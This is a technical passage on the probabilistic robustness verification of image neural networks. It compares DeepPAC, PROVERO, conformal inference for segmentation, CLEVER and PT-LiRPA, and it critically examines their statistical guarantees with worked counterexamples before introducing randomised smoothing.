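### Radii between ERAN's and PROVERO's

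Li and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each tool would certify on 12 MNIST networks with up to 1.65 million parameters, using θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. ERAN gave a lower limit on the true worst-case radius, and a projected gradient descent attack gave an upper limit. DeepPAC's radius mostly fell between these limits. PROVERO's was usually above 100 brightness steps out of 255, well above the radius at which the attack found violations.

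The pattern was similar on three CIFAR-10 networks. ERAN certified almost no images at a radius of 4 brightness steps or more. PROVERO certified a larger share of images than survived the attack, and the share it certified barely changed as the radius grew from 2 to 8.

DeepPAC also ran on much larger networks. On CIFAR-10, it estimated radii of 1 to 17 brightness steps for residual networks with up to 58 million parameters. On ImageNet, it was tested at a radius of 4 steps on two ResNet50 networks trained to resist attacks. With images from ten classes, it certified 30 of 50 for one network and 29 of 50 for the other, taking about half an hour per image. With all 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues fitted a single function to the margin to save time, and DeepPAC certified only 10 of 50 and 6 of 50. The margin involves a maximum over the other classes, so it is further from affine than a single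 score difference.

The corner where the affine function is worst is also a good place to look for a violation. Li and colleagues tried this on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, whose weights are not public, using a photograph of a dandelion, a radius of 5 brightness steps and 49,600 draws. DeepPAC did not certify the region, and when they submitted the image at the worst corner, the service's top label changed from "dandelion" to "sky".

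### What the fit adds

Li and colleagues conclude that DeepPAC is more precise than PROVERO. But PROVERO's large radii are still valid, because it checks whether violations are rare among random changes, not whether any exist. At a radius of 100 steps, fewer than 1% of random changes may well cause violations, even if an attack finds one at 10 steps.

Li and colleagues prove that if a region passes DeepPAC's check, its violation probability is at most θ, with confidence 1 − δ. PROVERO's certificate has the same form, but DeepPAC's radii are smaller because it also requires the affine function to stay negative at the corner of the region where it is largest. Changing the statistical settings had little effect on the radii. When Li and colleagues raised θ from 0.01 to 0.1 on the residual networks, no radius changed by more than one step.

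The worst-corner requirement can reveal a violation that random draws would practically never find, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs. An affine model fits this classifier perfectly, so λ is zero and the worst corner is exactly the violation an attacker would construct.

However, this works only if the network behaves at the corners as it does on typical draws. For the linear classifier, the sum S of the random changes has a standard deviation of 32ε, so nearly all draws have a sum within 160ε of zero. At the worst corner S is −3,072ε, which is 96 standard deviations away. Now consider a network with the margin

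m(x) = 4,000ε + S − max(0, −S − 320ε).

The ReLU is active only when S falls below −320ε, which has a probability of less than 10⁻²¹, so DeepPAC would practically never sample such a point. It would fit 4,000ε + S with no error, find a minimum of 928ε at the worst corner and certify the region, although the true margin at that corner is −1,824ε. The certificate would still be correct as a statement about how often violations occur. Running the network once more at that corner would expose the violation in this example, but violations can also lie away from the affine function's minimum.

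### Conformal inference for many outputs

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, sky or pedestrian. BiSeNet, a network for the CamVid driving scenes, computes 12 class scores for each of 720 × 960 pixels, or 8,294,400 scores. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) bounded all these scores at once by conformal inference, which predicts the range of a new value from the ranks of earlier ones. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) changed the simple model and compared the method with others.

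In its most basic form, the method uses a constant as its simple model. A first set of random draws supplies the average c of the outputs and, for each output k, the largest deviation τₖ from that average. A second set of n draws is for calibration. Each calibration draw, with outputs y, receives the score

R = max { |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ : all outputs k }.

The user sorts the scores and picks the one at rank ℓ, written R₍ℓ₎. The reachable set, meaning the set meant to contain the network's outputs, is the box

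|yₖ − cₖ| ≤ τₖ R₍ℓ₎ for every k.

A new output lies inside the box exactly when its score is at most R₍ℓ₎. The maximum in the formula lets one score cover all the outputs, so there is no need to divide the error probability among eight million separate claims.

A new draw from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls inside the box with probability ℓ/(n + 1). To make this at least 1 − θ, the usual choice is ℓ = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − θ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. But this probability is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a box that is too small.

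For a particular calibration set, the probability that a new draw falls inside the box is called the coverage. It varies from set to set according to a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, whatever the network. The coverage is 1 − θ or less only if at most n − ℓ of the n draws come from the most extreme share θ of the distribution. The probability of that is

δ = ∑ᵢ₌₀ⁿ⁻ˡ C(n, i) θⁱ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

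where the sum runs up to i = n − ℓ. This is the Clopper–Pearson formula from the opening section, with n − ℓ draws outside the box instead of k violations. The result is a guarantee on two levels: with confidence 1 − δ, the box contains more than a share 1 − θ of new outputs.

#### An example with 8,000 draws

Take n = 8,000 and θ = 0.001. The usual rule gives ℓ = 7,993, which leaves seven draws outside the box. The formula then gives δ = 0.45, so almost half of all calibration sets would produce a box with less than 99.9% coverage. Hashemi and colleagues instead used ℓ = 7,999, which leaves one draw outside:

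δ = 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003.

The confidence is therefore 99.7%. With ℓ = 8,000 it would be 99.97%, but the most extreme draw would then set the size of the box.

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) use a box of this last kind in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* for YOLO, a network that finds objects in images. At 640 × 640 pixels with three colour channels, YOLO has 1.2 million inputs, and they estimate that even basic bound propagation could take more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. The number of samples their method needs does not depend on the number of inputs or outputs, and is 2,444 for θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. DeepPAC without its shortcuts would need about 246 million samples for one affine function.

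YOLO proposes many overlapping rectangles and then discards duplicates in a separate step. Liu and colleagues use an optimisation solver to check whether the object is still detected after this step for every output in the box. If the solver finds an output for which it is not, they estimate from further samples how close the network can come to that output. If the network cannot come close, they remove a ball around that output from the box and run the solver again.

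### Why boxes grow loose

A box bounds each output separately, so it doesn't capture how outputs vary together. Suppose the score for "sky" at one pixel varies between 4 and 6, and the score for "tree" is always 1 lower. Sky always scores higher, but the two intervals, [4, 6] and [3, 5], overlap, so the box contains outputs for which tree scores higher. With millions of outputs, almost all of the box consists of combinations that the network never produces.

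The maximum in the score R makes this worse, because one unusual output widens the box in every direction. Suppose CamVid's 8.3 million outputs were independent and normally distributed, and the user took 4,000 draws to compute the deviations τₖ and 8,000 for calibration. Each interval would be nearly twice as wide as one output alone would require.

In their first paper, Hashemi and colleagues replaced the constant with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the large one. A deterministic verifier computes the small network's reachable set, and conformal inference is needed only to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs with a box. Adding every point of the box to every point of the reachable set gives the final set. The differences are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the box is smaller than it was with the constant, and the small network's reachable set captures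 which outputs vary together.

Training a network with eight million outputs is difficult. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, the documentation from Hashemi's research group, describes a way to reduce the number of values the network must predict. The method uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the outputs vary most, then trains the small network to predict only the position along those directions. The small network's inputs are the coefficients that control the perturbation, such as how much to darken each pixel. When there are very many coefficients, the method uses the plain box instead.

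#### The clipping block

The second paper removes the small network. It takes up to 4,000 sampled outputs and forms their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. A linear program, called the clipping block, moves any new output to a point in this hull, chosen to minimise the largest change to any coordinate. The simple model is the original network followed by the clipping block. It needs no training, and its outputs always lie in the hull. Calibration measures how far the clipping moves new outputs. For segmentation, Hashemi and colleagues clip only the output's position along the main directions, so the measured error also includes the part of the output that lies outside those directions.

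The small ReLU network's reachable set includes its predictions for every permitted perturbation, even those at the corners, so it extrapolates as DeepPAC's affine function does. The convex hull contains only averages of the sampled outputs, so it does not account for perturbations unlike the sampled ones.

### The segmentation experiments

Hashemi and colleagues decide whether a pixel is robust by computing an interval for each class score from the final set. The pixel is robust if the lower end for its original class is above the upper ends for all the others, and non-robust if this is true of another class instead. Otherwise, it is unknown. This test loses much of the benefit of the better-shaped set. In the example above, the sky pixel would still be unknown, because its two intervals overlap whatever the shape of the set. Bounding the difference between the two scores, as α,β-CROWN does,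 would avoid the problem.

They ran the method on 200 test images from each of four collections:

| Images | Parameters | Outputs | Calibration draws | Coverage | Confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (lung segmentation) | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 min |
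| Driving scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 921 | 99% | 99.9% | 3.5 min |

The first three tests used the clipping block and the last used the plain box. (For Cityscapes, the paper reports a confidence of 99.7%, but its formula gives 99.9%.) α,β-CROWN and NNV's deterministic analysis both ran out of memory on the first three networks, on the same machine with 48 GB of GPU memory.

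To see how tight the bounds were, Hashemi and colleagues made a million further draws for one CamVid image. The ranges of the scores in these draws added up to 53% of the total width of the certified ranges, and about three draws in a million fell outside the certified ranges. Calibration that leaves one calibration draw outside should leave about 250 in a million new draws outside on average, so the certified ranges are considerably wider than the guarantee requires.

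On Cityscapes, the plain box left less than 0.08% of pixels uncertified, while two methods based on randomised smoothing left between 5% and 39% at the same ℓ2 radii. This comparison greatly overstates the advantage of conformal inference, because the smoothing certificates cover every input in the ball, though for a noise-averaged version of the network, while the conformal ones cover random draws. The changes in these draws are also minute, as in PROVERO's ImageNet tests. Even at the largest radius, 0.82, a draw typically changes each of the 6.3 million input values by less than a tenth of a brightness step (assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1), so it would be surprising if many labels changed.

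### Are the sampled inputs adversarial?

Hashemi and colleagues describe the perturbed images as "adversarial examples" whose coefficients are unknown but bounded. They define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same for all of these images. Their guarantee is weaker: for at least 99.9% of new images from the sampling distribution, every pixel marked as robust keeps its label. The guarantee doesn't apply to images from any other distribution.

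Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, distinguish adversarial robustness, against deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, against unintended changes such as blur, rain or transmission errors. By these definitions, the segmentation experiments measure corruption robustness, because the perturbations are not chosen to cause mistakes.

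Random changes can have much less effect than the worst one, as they did for the linear classifier in the opening section. In one CamVid test, the perturbation darkens 41,472 pixels in three colour channels, which gives 124,416 coefficients. If a score depended equally and linearly on all of them and the coefficients were uniformly distributed, the worst combination would put the score 611 standard deviations from its average.

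The word "adversarial" would be justified if the draws came from an attack. Conformal inference works with any distribution, so a tester could run a randomised attack thousands of times and calibrate on the images it produces. The certificate would then cover new runs of that attack, but not runs of a different or better attack.

### The probabilistic mode in NNV

NNV is a MATLAB verifier from Vanderbilt University, where Hashemi and colleagues also work. It normally computes reachable sets with star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the multipliers. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) added conformal inference as a second, probabilistic mode for networks that are intractable to analyse deterministically. The two modes share an engine, so features written for the deterministic mode also work in the probabilistic one.

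Tumlin and colleagues apply the new mode to lung X-rays and write that it substantially reduces conservatism "relative to exact methods". An exact reachable set has no conservatism to reduce, because it contains every possible output and nothing else. A probabilistic set can be smaller only by leaving out some possible outputs.

NNV came fifth in the 2026 verification competition, and n2v, another tool from Vanderbilt, came eighth. The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues describe have no separate category for statistical certificates. Despite the penalty for wrong answers, a tool that reported such certificates as proofs would gain points on average if fewer than one in 16 were wrong.

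The main drawback for users is that each certificate covers only one image, and VeriVITAL notes that the calibration has to be repeated for every new input. At CamVid's average of 18.3 minutes per image, certifying the 200 test images would take about 61 hours for a single type and size of perturbation.

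## Estimating the worst case from samples: CLEVER and PT-LiRPA

A conformal box covers most random draws, but it can leave out the extreme outputs that an attacker looks for. CLEVER and PT-LiRPA try to estimate extremes using extreme value theory, which predicts the largest or smallest values of a quantity from a random sample. CLEVER estimates how steeply the margin can fall within the perturbation region and converts this into a radius that should contain no violation. PT-LiRPA estimates the highest and lowest values of every hidden unit's sum and feeds these ranges to a linear relaxation such as CROWN.

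### How close samples come to an extreme

The sum S of 3,072 random input changes, from the earlier example, can range from −3,072ε to 3,072ε but has a standard deviation of only 32ε. Most of PT-LiRPA's experiments use 350,000 draws. The largest value of S in that many draws is typically about 149ε, or 5% of the true maximum. A billion draws would raise it to about 195ε.

Extreme value theory tries to fill this gap by extrapolation. Suppose a function has the minimum l\* over the region, and the share of the region where the function is within t of l\* is proportional to tᵃ for small t. As the number of draws grows, the distance between the lowest draw and l\*, suitably scaled, approaches the distribution

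P(distance ≤ x) = 1 − exp(−xᵃ).

Laurens de Haan used this law in 1981 to construct a confidence interval for the minimum of a function. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* extends the approach to functions that reach their minimum at several points.

The exponent a describes how rare the nearly minimal inputs are. For a smooth function of k inputs with its minimum inside the region, a is normally k/2. A linear function on a box has its minimum at a corner, which gives a = k. Close to the minimum, halving the remaining distance takes about 2ᵃ times as many draws, or 2³⁰⁷² times as many for S. The law is correct for S in the limit, but no feasible sample gets near enough to the corner for it to apply.

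### CLEVER: from gradients to a radius

CLEVER avoids part of this problem by sampling gradients instead of outputs. For another class j, let g(x) be the true class's score minus the score of class j. If the size of g's gradient never exceeds L in the ball, then g falls by at most L times the distance moved, so class j cannot overtake the true class within the radius

r = g(x₀) / L.

The smallest valid L is the local Lipschitz constant. For ℓ2 distances, the size of the gradient is its ordinary length, and for ℓ∞ distances it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

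Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate L as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 inputs uniformly from a ball of radius R around x₀, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest size.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its distribution function is G(y) = exp(−((L − y)/b)ᶜ) for y below L and 1 above it, so L is the highest possible value. The fit chooses L, b and c to make the observed maxima as likely as possible.
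4. Return g(x₀)/L, or R if that is smaller.

The image's overall robustness score is the lowest score over all the other classes. CLEVER needs the network's gradients but works the same way for any architecture. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, one batch took 8.9 seconds on a 2017 graphics card, so 500 batches take about 74 minutes per target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

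For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single sampled gradient gives the exact answer, even with 3,072 inputs. An older method, by Wood and Zhang, takes the slope of g between pairs of random points. If all 3,072 weights are 1, the true constant is 3,072, but a typical slope in ℓ∞ distance would be about 20 because random changes mostly cancel. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the older method gave radii far above those at which attacks succeeded.

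#### Why the fit can miss a steep region

The extreme value theorem behind the fit does not apply to ReLU networks. A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient takes finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues show for networks with one hidden layer. With large enough batches, every batch maximum would equal the highest of these values, leaving no smooth distribution to fit.

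Their justification is therefore empirical. For each network and type of target, a goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution on 93% to 100% of images. But a good fit to the observed maxima doesn't rule out a steep region that the samples missed.

CLEVER would overestimate the robustness of the network with a hidden kink from the previous section, whose margin is 4,000ε + S − max(0, −S − 320ε). Random draws almost never activate its ReLU, so every gradient that CLEVER samples would have size 3,072, although the size is 6,144 once the ReLU is active. With R = ε, CLEVER would return its maximum score, ε, even though lowering every input by about 0.70ε produces a violation.

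*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that even approximating this constant is hard in general, so no sampling method can be reliable on all networks unless it is very slow on some of them. *LipBaB* (2021), which computes the constant exactly by branch and bound, classifies CLEVER as a heuristic.

### When the lower bound is too high

CLEVER's score estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest violation. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the same distance, so a score above the attack's distance cannot be a valid lower bound.

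On a small network where the exact distance was available, CLEVER scores were too low on average, which is the safe direction. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports averages over 100 images in ℓ∞ distance. The score was 0.0235 against an exact distance of 0.0415 for the runner-up class, and 0.0428 against 0.0777 for a random class. Fast-Lin, a fast deterministic method that the same paper introduces, certified 0.0191 and 0.0309. The CLEVER scores were somewhat closer to the exact distances but, unlike Fast-Lin's values, were not proven bounds.

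Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attacks on 11 networks. The ℓ∞ scores were usually several times smaller than the attack distances. The ℓ2 scores were closer to the attack distances and sometimes above them, as these averages show:

| Network | Target class | CLEVER score (ℓ2) | Distance found by attack (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary ReLUs | least likely | 1.257 | 2.377 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
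| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |
| Inception-v3 | runner-up | 0.234 | 0.287 |

The first two rows are the most worrying. The defence is a bounded ReLU, which stops rising above a fixed value. It multiplied the CLEVER score by 2.6, although the attack needed a slightly smaller change than before. Weng and colleagues take higher scores on the defended MNIST networks as evidence of greater resilience. A simpler explanation is that a bounded ReLU has zero gradient above its limit, so fewer of the sampled gradients are large.

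The CIFAR-10 network in the fourth row has smooth units, so the same explanation doesn't apply. Its scores for the least likely, random and runner-up classes were almost identical (0.620, 0.597 and 0.599), while the attack distance fell from 1.123 to 0.262. The one-hidden-layer MNIST network shows the same odd pattern, so these rows may contain a mistake.

Averages also hide errors on individual images. The ℓ2 score exceeded the attack distance on 15% to 25% of images for Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and on at most 4% for ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small for Inception-v3. These figures count only the errors found with one attack, and a stronger attack could find more.

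### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018) summarised the general problem in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients, by design or by accident, are useless for finding violations. Gradient-based attacks then fail, so a vulnerable network looks robust. Goodfellow argued that gradient masking also causes CLEVER to overestimate robustness.

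His example adds a staircase function to the input of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to a whole number. With c = 255, this only reduces the precision of the input to about 8 bits. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

CLEVER's theory requires a Lipschitz-continuous function, so it does not cover a staircase. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous, and made the ramps so narrow that samples almost never land on one. With many inputs the ramps have to be extremely narrow, because a sample has zero gradient only if every input misses its ramps. For all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples to have zero gradient with 99% probability in a network with 3,072 inputs, the ramps could take up only about 6 × 10⁻¹² of each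 step. But ordinary rounding has no ramps, so the practical problem remains.

Goodfellow also pointed out that digital computers round every number. A sigmoid unit's output levels off for large inputs, and its gradient there can be so small that it rounds to exactly zero. CLEVER cannot detect this, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

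In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works. They avoid one common form of saturation by using the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities. For a staircase or similar layer, they compute gradients as if the layer passed its input through unchanged, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced for attacking masked networks.

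They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet and 100 ImageNet images. One version of the network first reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and another first compressed the image as a JPEG. For the runner-up class, the original network's average score was 0.142, compared with 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with compression. Neither transformation raised the score, so the technique prevents the failure in Goodfellow's example when the designer knows which layer is responsible.

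However, the score then describes the network without its staircase. With 3 bits, each step is 32 brightness levels high, so changing a pixel by a single level can change what the network receives by 32 levels. The substitute gradients don't account for these jumps, so the score may exceed the real distance to a violation. The reply also doesn't help a designer who is unaware of the masking.

The same paper proposes a second-order score for smooth networks. It uses the gradient at x₀ and an estimate of how fast the gradient can change, again obtained through sampling and extreme value theory. On a CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score averaged 0.026 when the target was the runner-up class, compared with 0.024 for the original score. For the other two types of target, its average was lower than the original's.

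### PT-LiRPA: sampled ranges in a linear relaxation

CROWN's bounds are loose partly because it overestimates the range of each hidden unit's sum. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli propose PT-LiRPA, which replaces these ranges with the smallest and largest values seen in random draws. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so the last step still minimises a linear function over the whole perturbation region, including its corners.

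On the small network from the section on α,β-CROWN, the true minimum is −33 and CROWN's lower bound is −42. The true range of the sum s₃ is −36 to 22, but interval arithmetic gives −36 to 28. In 10,000 samples, Marzari and colleagues observed values from about −35.97 to 21.90, close to the true range. Using sampled ranges for all the hidden units raises the lower bound to −34.4.

Most of this improvement is genuine, since the exact ranges would give −34.55. The remaining 0.15 comes from sampled ranges that are slightly too narrow. This error is harmless here because −34.4 is still below −33, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that. If the sampled ranges are much too narrow, the "lower bound" can be above the true minimum.

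#### Wilks's tolerance limits

Samuel Wilks showed in 1942 how much of a distribution the extremes of a sample are likely to cover. By the argument used for a clean run in the opening section, the largest value in n draws is at least as high as the values across a share R or more of the region, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. For R = 0.999 and 99% confidence, this again requires 4,603 draws.

Marzari and colleagues apply this formula to the whole interval between the smallest and largest draws, but it is valid only for one end. For both ends together, the confidence is

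1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ.

With 4,603 draws this is 94.4%, and 99% takes about 6,640 draws.

The ranges of all the units also have to be right together. The paper divides the permitted failures among the m hidden units, which raises the number of draws per unit to

ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m),

where ψ is the overall confidence. It states that 10,000 draws are enough for the small network at R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, but with four hidden units the formula gives about 24,000. For a network with 2,000 hidden units, 350,000 draws per unit support R = 0.93, so up to 7% of the region could fall outside one range or another.

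If the resulting lower bound is positive, then with confidence ψ, violations make up at most a fraction 1 − R of the region. Random sampling that finds no violations gives the same kind of bound with far less computation. Marzari and colleagues recognise that this guarantee is weak and add a correction intended to cover the whole region.

### The extreme-value correction

Widening each range enough to include the true minimum and maximum would make the relaxation valid everywhere. The correction estimates how much widening is needed from the gap between the two most extreme samples.

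Sort the draws so that Y₁ is the lowest and Y₂ the next lowest. Under the limit law above, (Y₁ − l\*)ᵃ and (Y₂ − l\*)ᵃ are proportional to E₁ and E₁ + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are independent exponential variables with the same mean. Therefore

( (Y₁ − l\*) / (Y₂ − l\*) )ᵃ = E₁ / (E₁ + E₂),

and the right-hand side is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It is at most 1 − p with probability 1 − p. In that case

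Y₁ − l\* ≤ (1 − p)^(1/a) × (Y₂ − l\*).

Writing Y₂ − l\* as (Y₂ − Y₁) + (Y₁ − l\*) and solving for the missing distance gives

Y₁ − l\* ≤ (Y₂ − Y₁) / ( (1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1 ).

De Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, restates de Haan's interval with this exponent and gives a proof. The PT-LiRPA paper uses (1 − p)^(−a) instead. A different definition of a can't explain the difference, because the paper states the limit law with the same a, and its estimate of a from the spacing of the sorted draws approaches a rather than 1/a.

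The two formulas agree when a = 1. For larger a, the printed correction is too small, by a factor of about a² when p is small. Substituting it into the derivation shows that the interval contains the true minimum with probability (1 − p)^(a²), not 1 − p. At p = 0.01, that probability is 96% for a = 2 and 37% for a = 10.

The correction already falls short on the small network. The sum s₁ has a true maximum of 7, while the slopes in the paper imply a sampled maximum of about 6.97 and a corrected one of about 6.99. Since s₁ is a linear function of two inputs, a is 2, and a correction four times as large would have covered the maximum. Marzari and colleagues also applied the correction directly to the network's output. They report a range of −34.02 to 18.83, which misses the true maximum of about 18.86. They use this miss to argue for combining sampling with linear relaxation, and attribute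 it to the finite number of samples, but the correction is meant to cover what a finite sample misses.

### The same correction with 3,072 inputs

The errors are small with two inputs. For the sum S of 3,072 inputs, the true minimum is −3,072ε, but the lowest of 350,000 draws is about −149ε. The correction would have to be about 2,900ε, while the gap between the two lowest draws is typically about 6.7ε.

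Neither formula gives an accurate correction with the true exponent, a = 3,072. At p = 0.01, the printed formula gives a correction of almost zero, while the correct one gives about two million ε, which is valid but too large to be useful.

PT-LiRPA has to estimate the true exponent from the draws. The draws come from the bell-shaped middle of the distribution, so the estimate would typically be about 3. With that estimate, the printed formula extends the range by about 200ε, to about −355ε. Even the correct formula would extend it by only about 2,100ε and fall short of the true minimum. With so many inputs, correcting the exponent in the formula is therefore not enough, because the limit law doesn't describe the sample.

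Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a first-layer unit's sum, so there is no need to estimate it. The PT-LiRPA paper describes sampling every hidden unit, and the worked example replaces the exact first-layer ranges with sampled ones. In that layer, sampling can only make the result less reliable. Interval arithmetic is not exact for deeper units, but they too depend on many inputs whose random changes largely cancel.

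The hidden-kink network shows how this can produce a false certificate. The input to its ReLU is −S − 320ε, which ranges from about −470ε to −170ε in 350,000 draws. Without a correction, the ReLU appears always inactive, so PT-LiRPA drops it. The region then passes, as it did with DeepPAC, although its worst corner violates the property. Widening the range by a typical correction of 200ε at each end would make the ReLU look slightly unstable, but the region would still pass.

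Sampled ranges don't always lead to false certificates. If the network is almost linear in the region, the relaxation hardly matters and the final minimisation over the whole box gives nearly the right answer. Marzari and colleagues compared their ten output ranges with the exact ones for one MNIST image and one network, and each of their ranges contained the corresponding exact range.

#### How small p has to be

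Each unit has two limits, and each limit fails with probability p, so the paper guarantees a confidence of at least 1 − 2mp for m units. The paper tests how large the corrections are with p = 0.01 and describes the final confidence as at least 99%. But with 50 or more hidden units, 1 − 2mp is zero or negative at this p, so the bound guarantees nothing.

For 99% confidence with 2,000 hidden units, p can be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The correction grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so it becomes about 4,000 times as large as at p = 0.01, where it already averaged 8% to 10% of the sampled extreme. Corrections that large would make the ranges far wider than those CROWN starts from. The later experiments report tight bounds with 1 − 2mp at 99% or more, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

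### The certified radii

For seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Marzari and colleagues searched for the largest ℓ∞ radius that PT-LiRPA would certify. They compared it with CROWN, randomised smoothing (which certifies a noise-averaged classifier) and *PROVEN* (2018), which combines linear bounds with probabilities for random noise. These are four of the seven results, averaged over ten images:

| Network | CROWN | *PROVEN* | Smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
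|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 sigmoid units | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 ReLUs | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA's largest gains over CROWN and PROVEN were 3.62 times and 3.31 times, both in the third row. Its largest gain over smoothing was 2.26 times, in the second row. In the last row, smoothing certified a larger radius than PT-LiRPA.

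Only the comparison with CROWN concerns the same claim about the same classifier. PROVEN assumes random changes, so its 99% is the probability that a random change is harmless, whereas PT-LiRPA's 99% is meant to be confidence that no change in the region is harmful. Smoothing covers every change, but for a different classifier. Its certificates are usually for ℓ2 distances, which have to be converted before the comparison. The PROVEN figures also come from the PROVEN paper, because the code was unavailable, so they may concern different images.

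Even the comparison with CROWN doesn't show how much of the gain is real, because CROWN's radii are too small and PT-LiRPA's may be too large. The table gives neither exact distances nor the distances at which attacks succeed, either of which would help to show how much is real. On the first network in the table, combining PT-LiRPA with α-CROWN, β-CROWN or a later version with cutting planes also made the certified radii at least 1.5 times as large. These methods leave less room for genuine improvement than CROWN does.

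Sampling almost certainly takes longer than the roughly 0.004 seconds per set of ranges that the paper reports for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network and describes as negligible. The first layer alone requires about 2.2 trillion multiplications for 350,000 draws, several times more than the experiment's graphics card can do in that time. The total certification time rose from 26 to 82 seconds over 120 sets of ranges. Marzari and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger radii, but it is also consistent with a sampling time of about half a second per set.

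### Competition benchmarks

Marzari and colleagues also built PT-LiRPA into α,β-CROWN and ran it on benchmarks from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. The table gives the number of proofs, counterexamples and undecided instances, in that order:

| Benchmark | Inputs that can vary | α,β-CROWN | With PT-LiRPA | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 5 | 42, 3, 0 | 42, 3, 0 | 26 s → 16 s |
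| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 15, 17, 0 | 15, 17, 0 | 90 s → 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, bias field | 16 | 69, 1, 2 | 71, 1, 0 | 1,554 s → 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 15, 3, 6 | 21, 3, 0 | 1,430 s → 426 s |

(A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across an image.)

PT-LiRPA decided all eight instances on which α,β-CROWN timed out, and took less than a third as long as α,β-CROWN on the two image benchmarks. Tighter ranges leave fewer unstable units, so branch and bound needs fewer splits.

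However, the stated confidence is too high for these runs. PT-LiRPA draws new samples and estimates the ranges again for every subproblem, and each new set of ranges can be wrong. The paper puts the confidence at 1 − 2mp for the whole run, but adding up the error probabilities over K subproblems gives only 1 − 2mpK.

The results also give little evidence about whether the sampled ranges are reliable. PT-LiRPA first runs a gradient-based attack, which can find violations without using the ranges. A tool that certified every instance on which it found no violation would have produced the same counts. Of the 149 instances PT-LiRPA certified, α,β-CROWN had already proved 141, so any method that certified those would have been right. The other eight have not been independently checked. Six of them are on TinyImageNet, where thousands of inputs can vary and the sampled ranges are likely to be furthest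 from the true ones.

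## Randomised smoothing: a worst-case guarantee from random samples

CLEVER and PT-LiRPA can both miss a steep region that their random samples don't reach. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise limits how fast each answer's share of the votes can change as the input moves, however abruptly the network's own output changes. Estimating the shares at one input is therefore enough to certify every input in an ℓ2 ball around it.

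Let f be the original classifier, or base network, and let z be Gaussian noise that changes every coordinate independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + z) = c ) is largest.

The certificate covers g and not f, so the base network may still have violations inside the certified ball.

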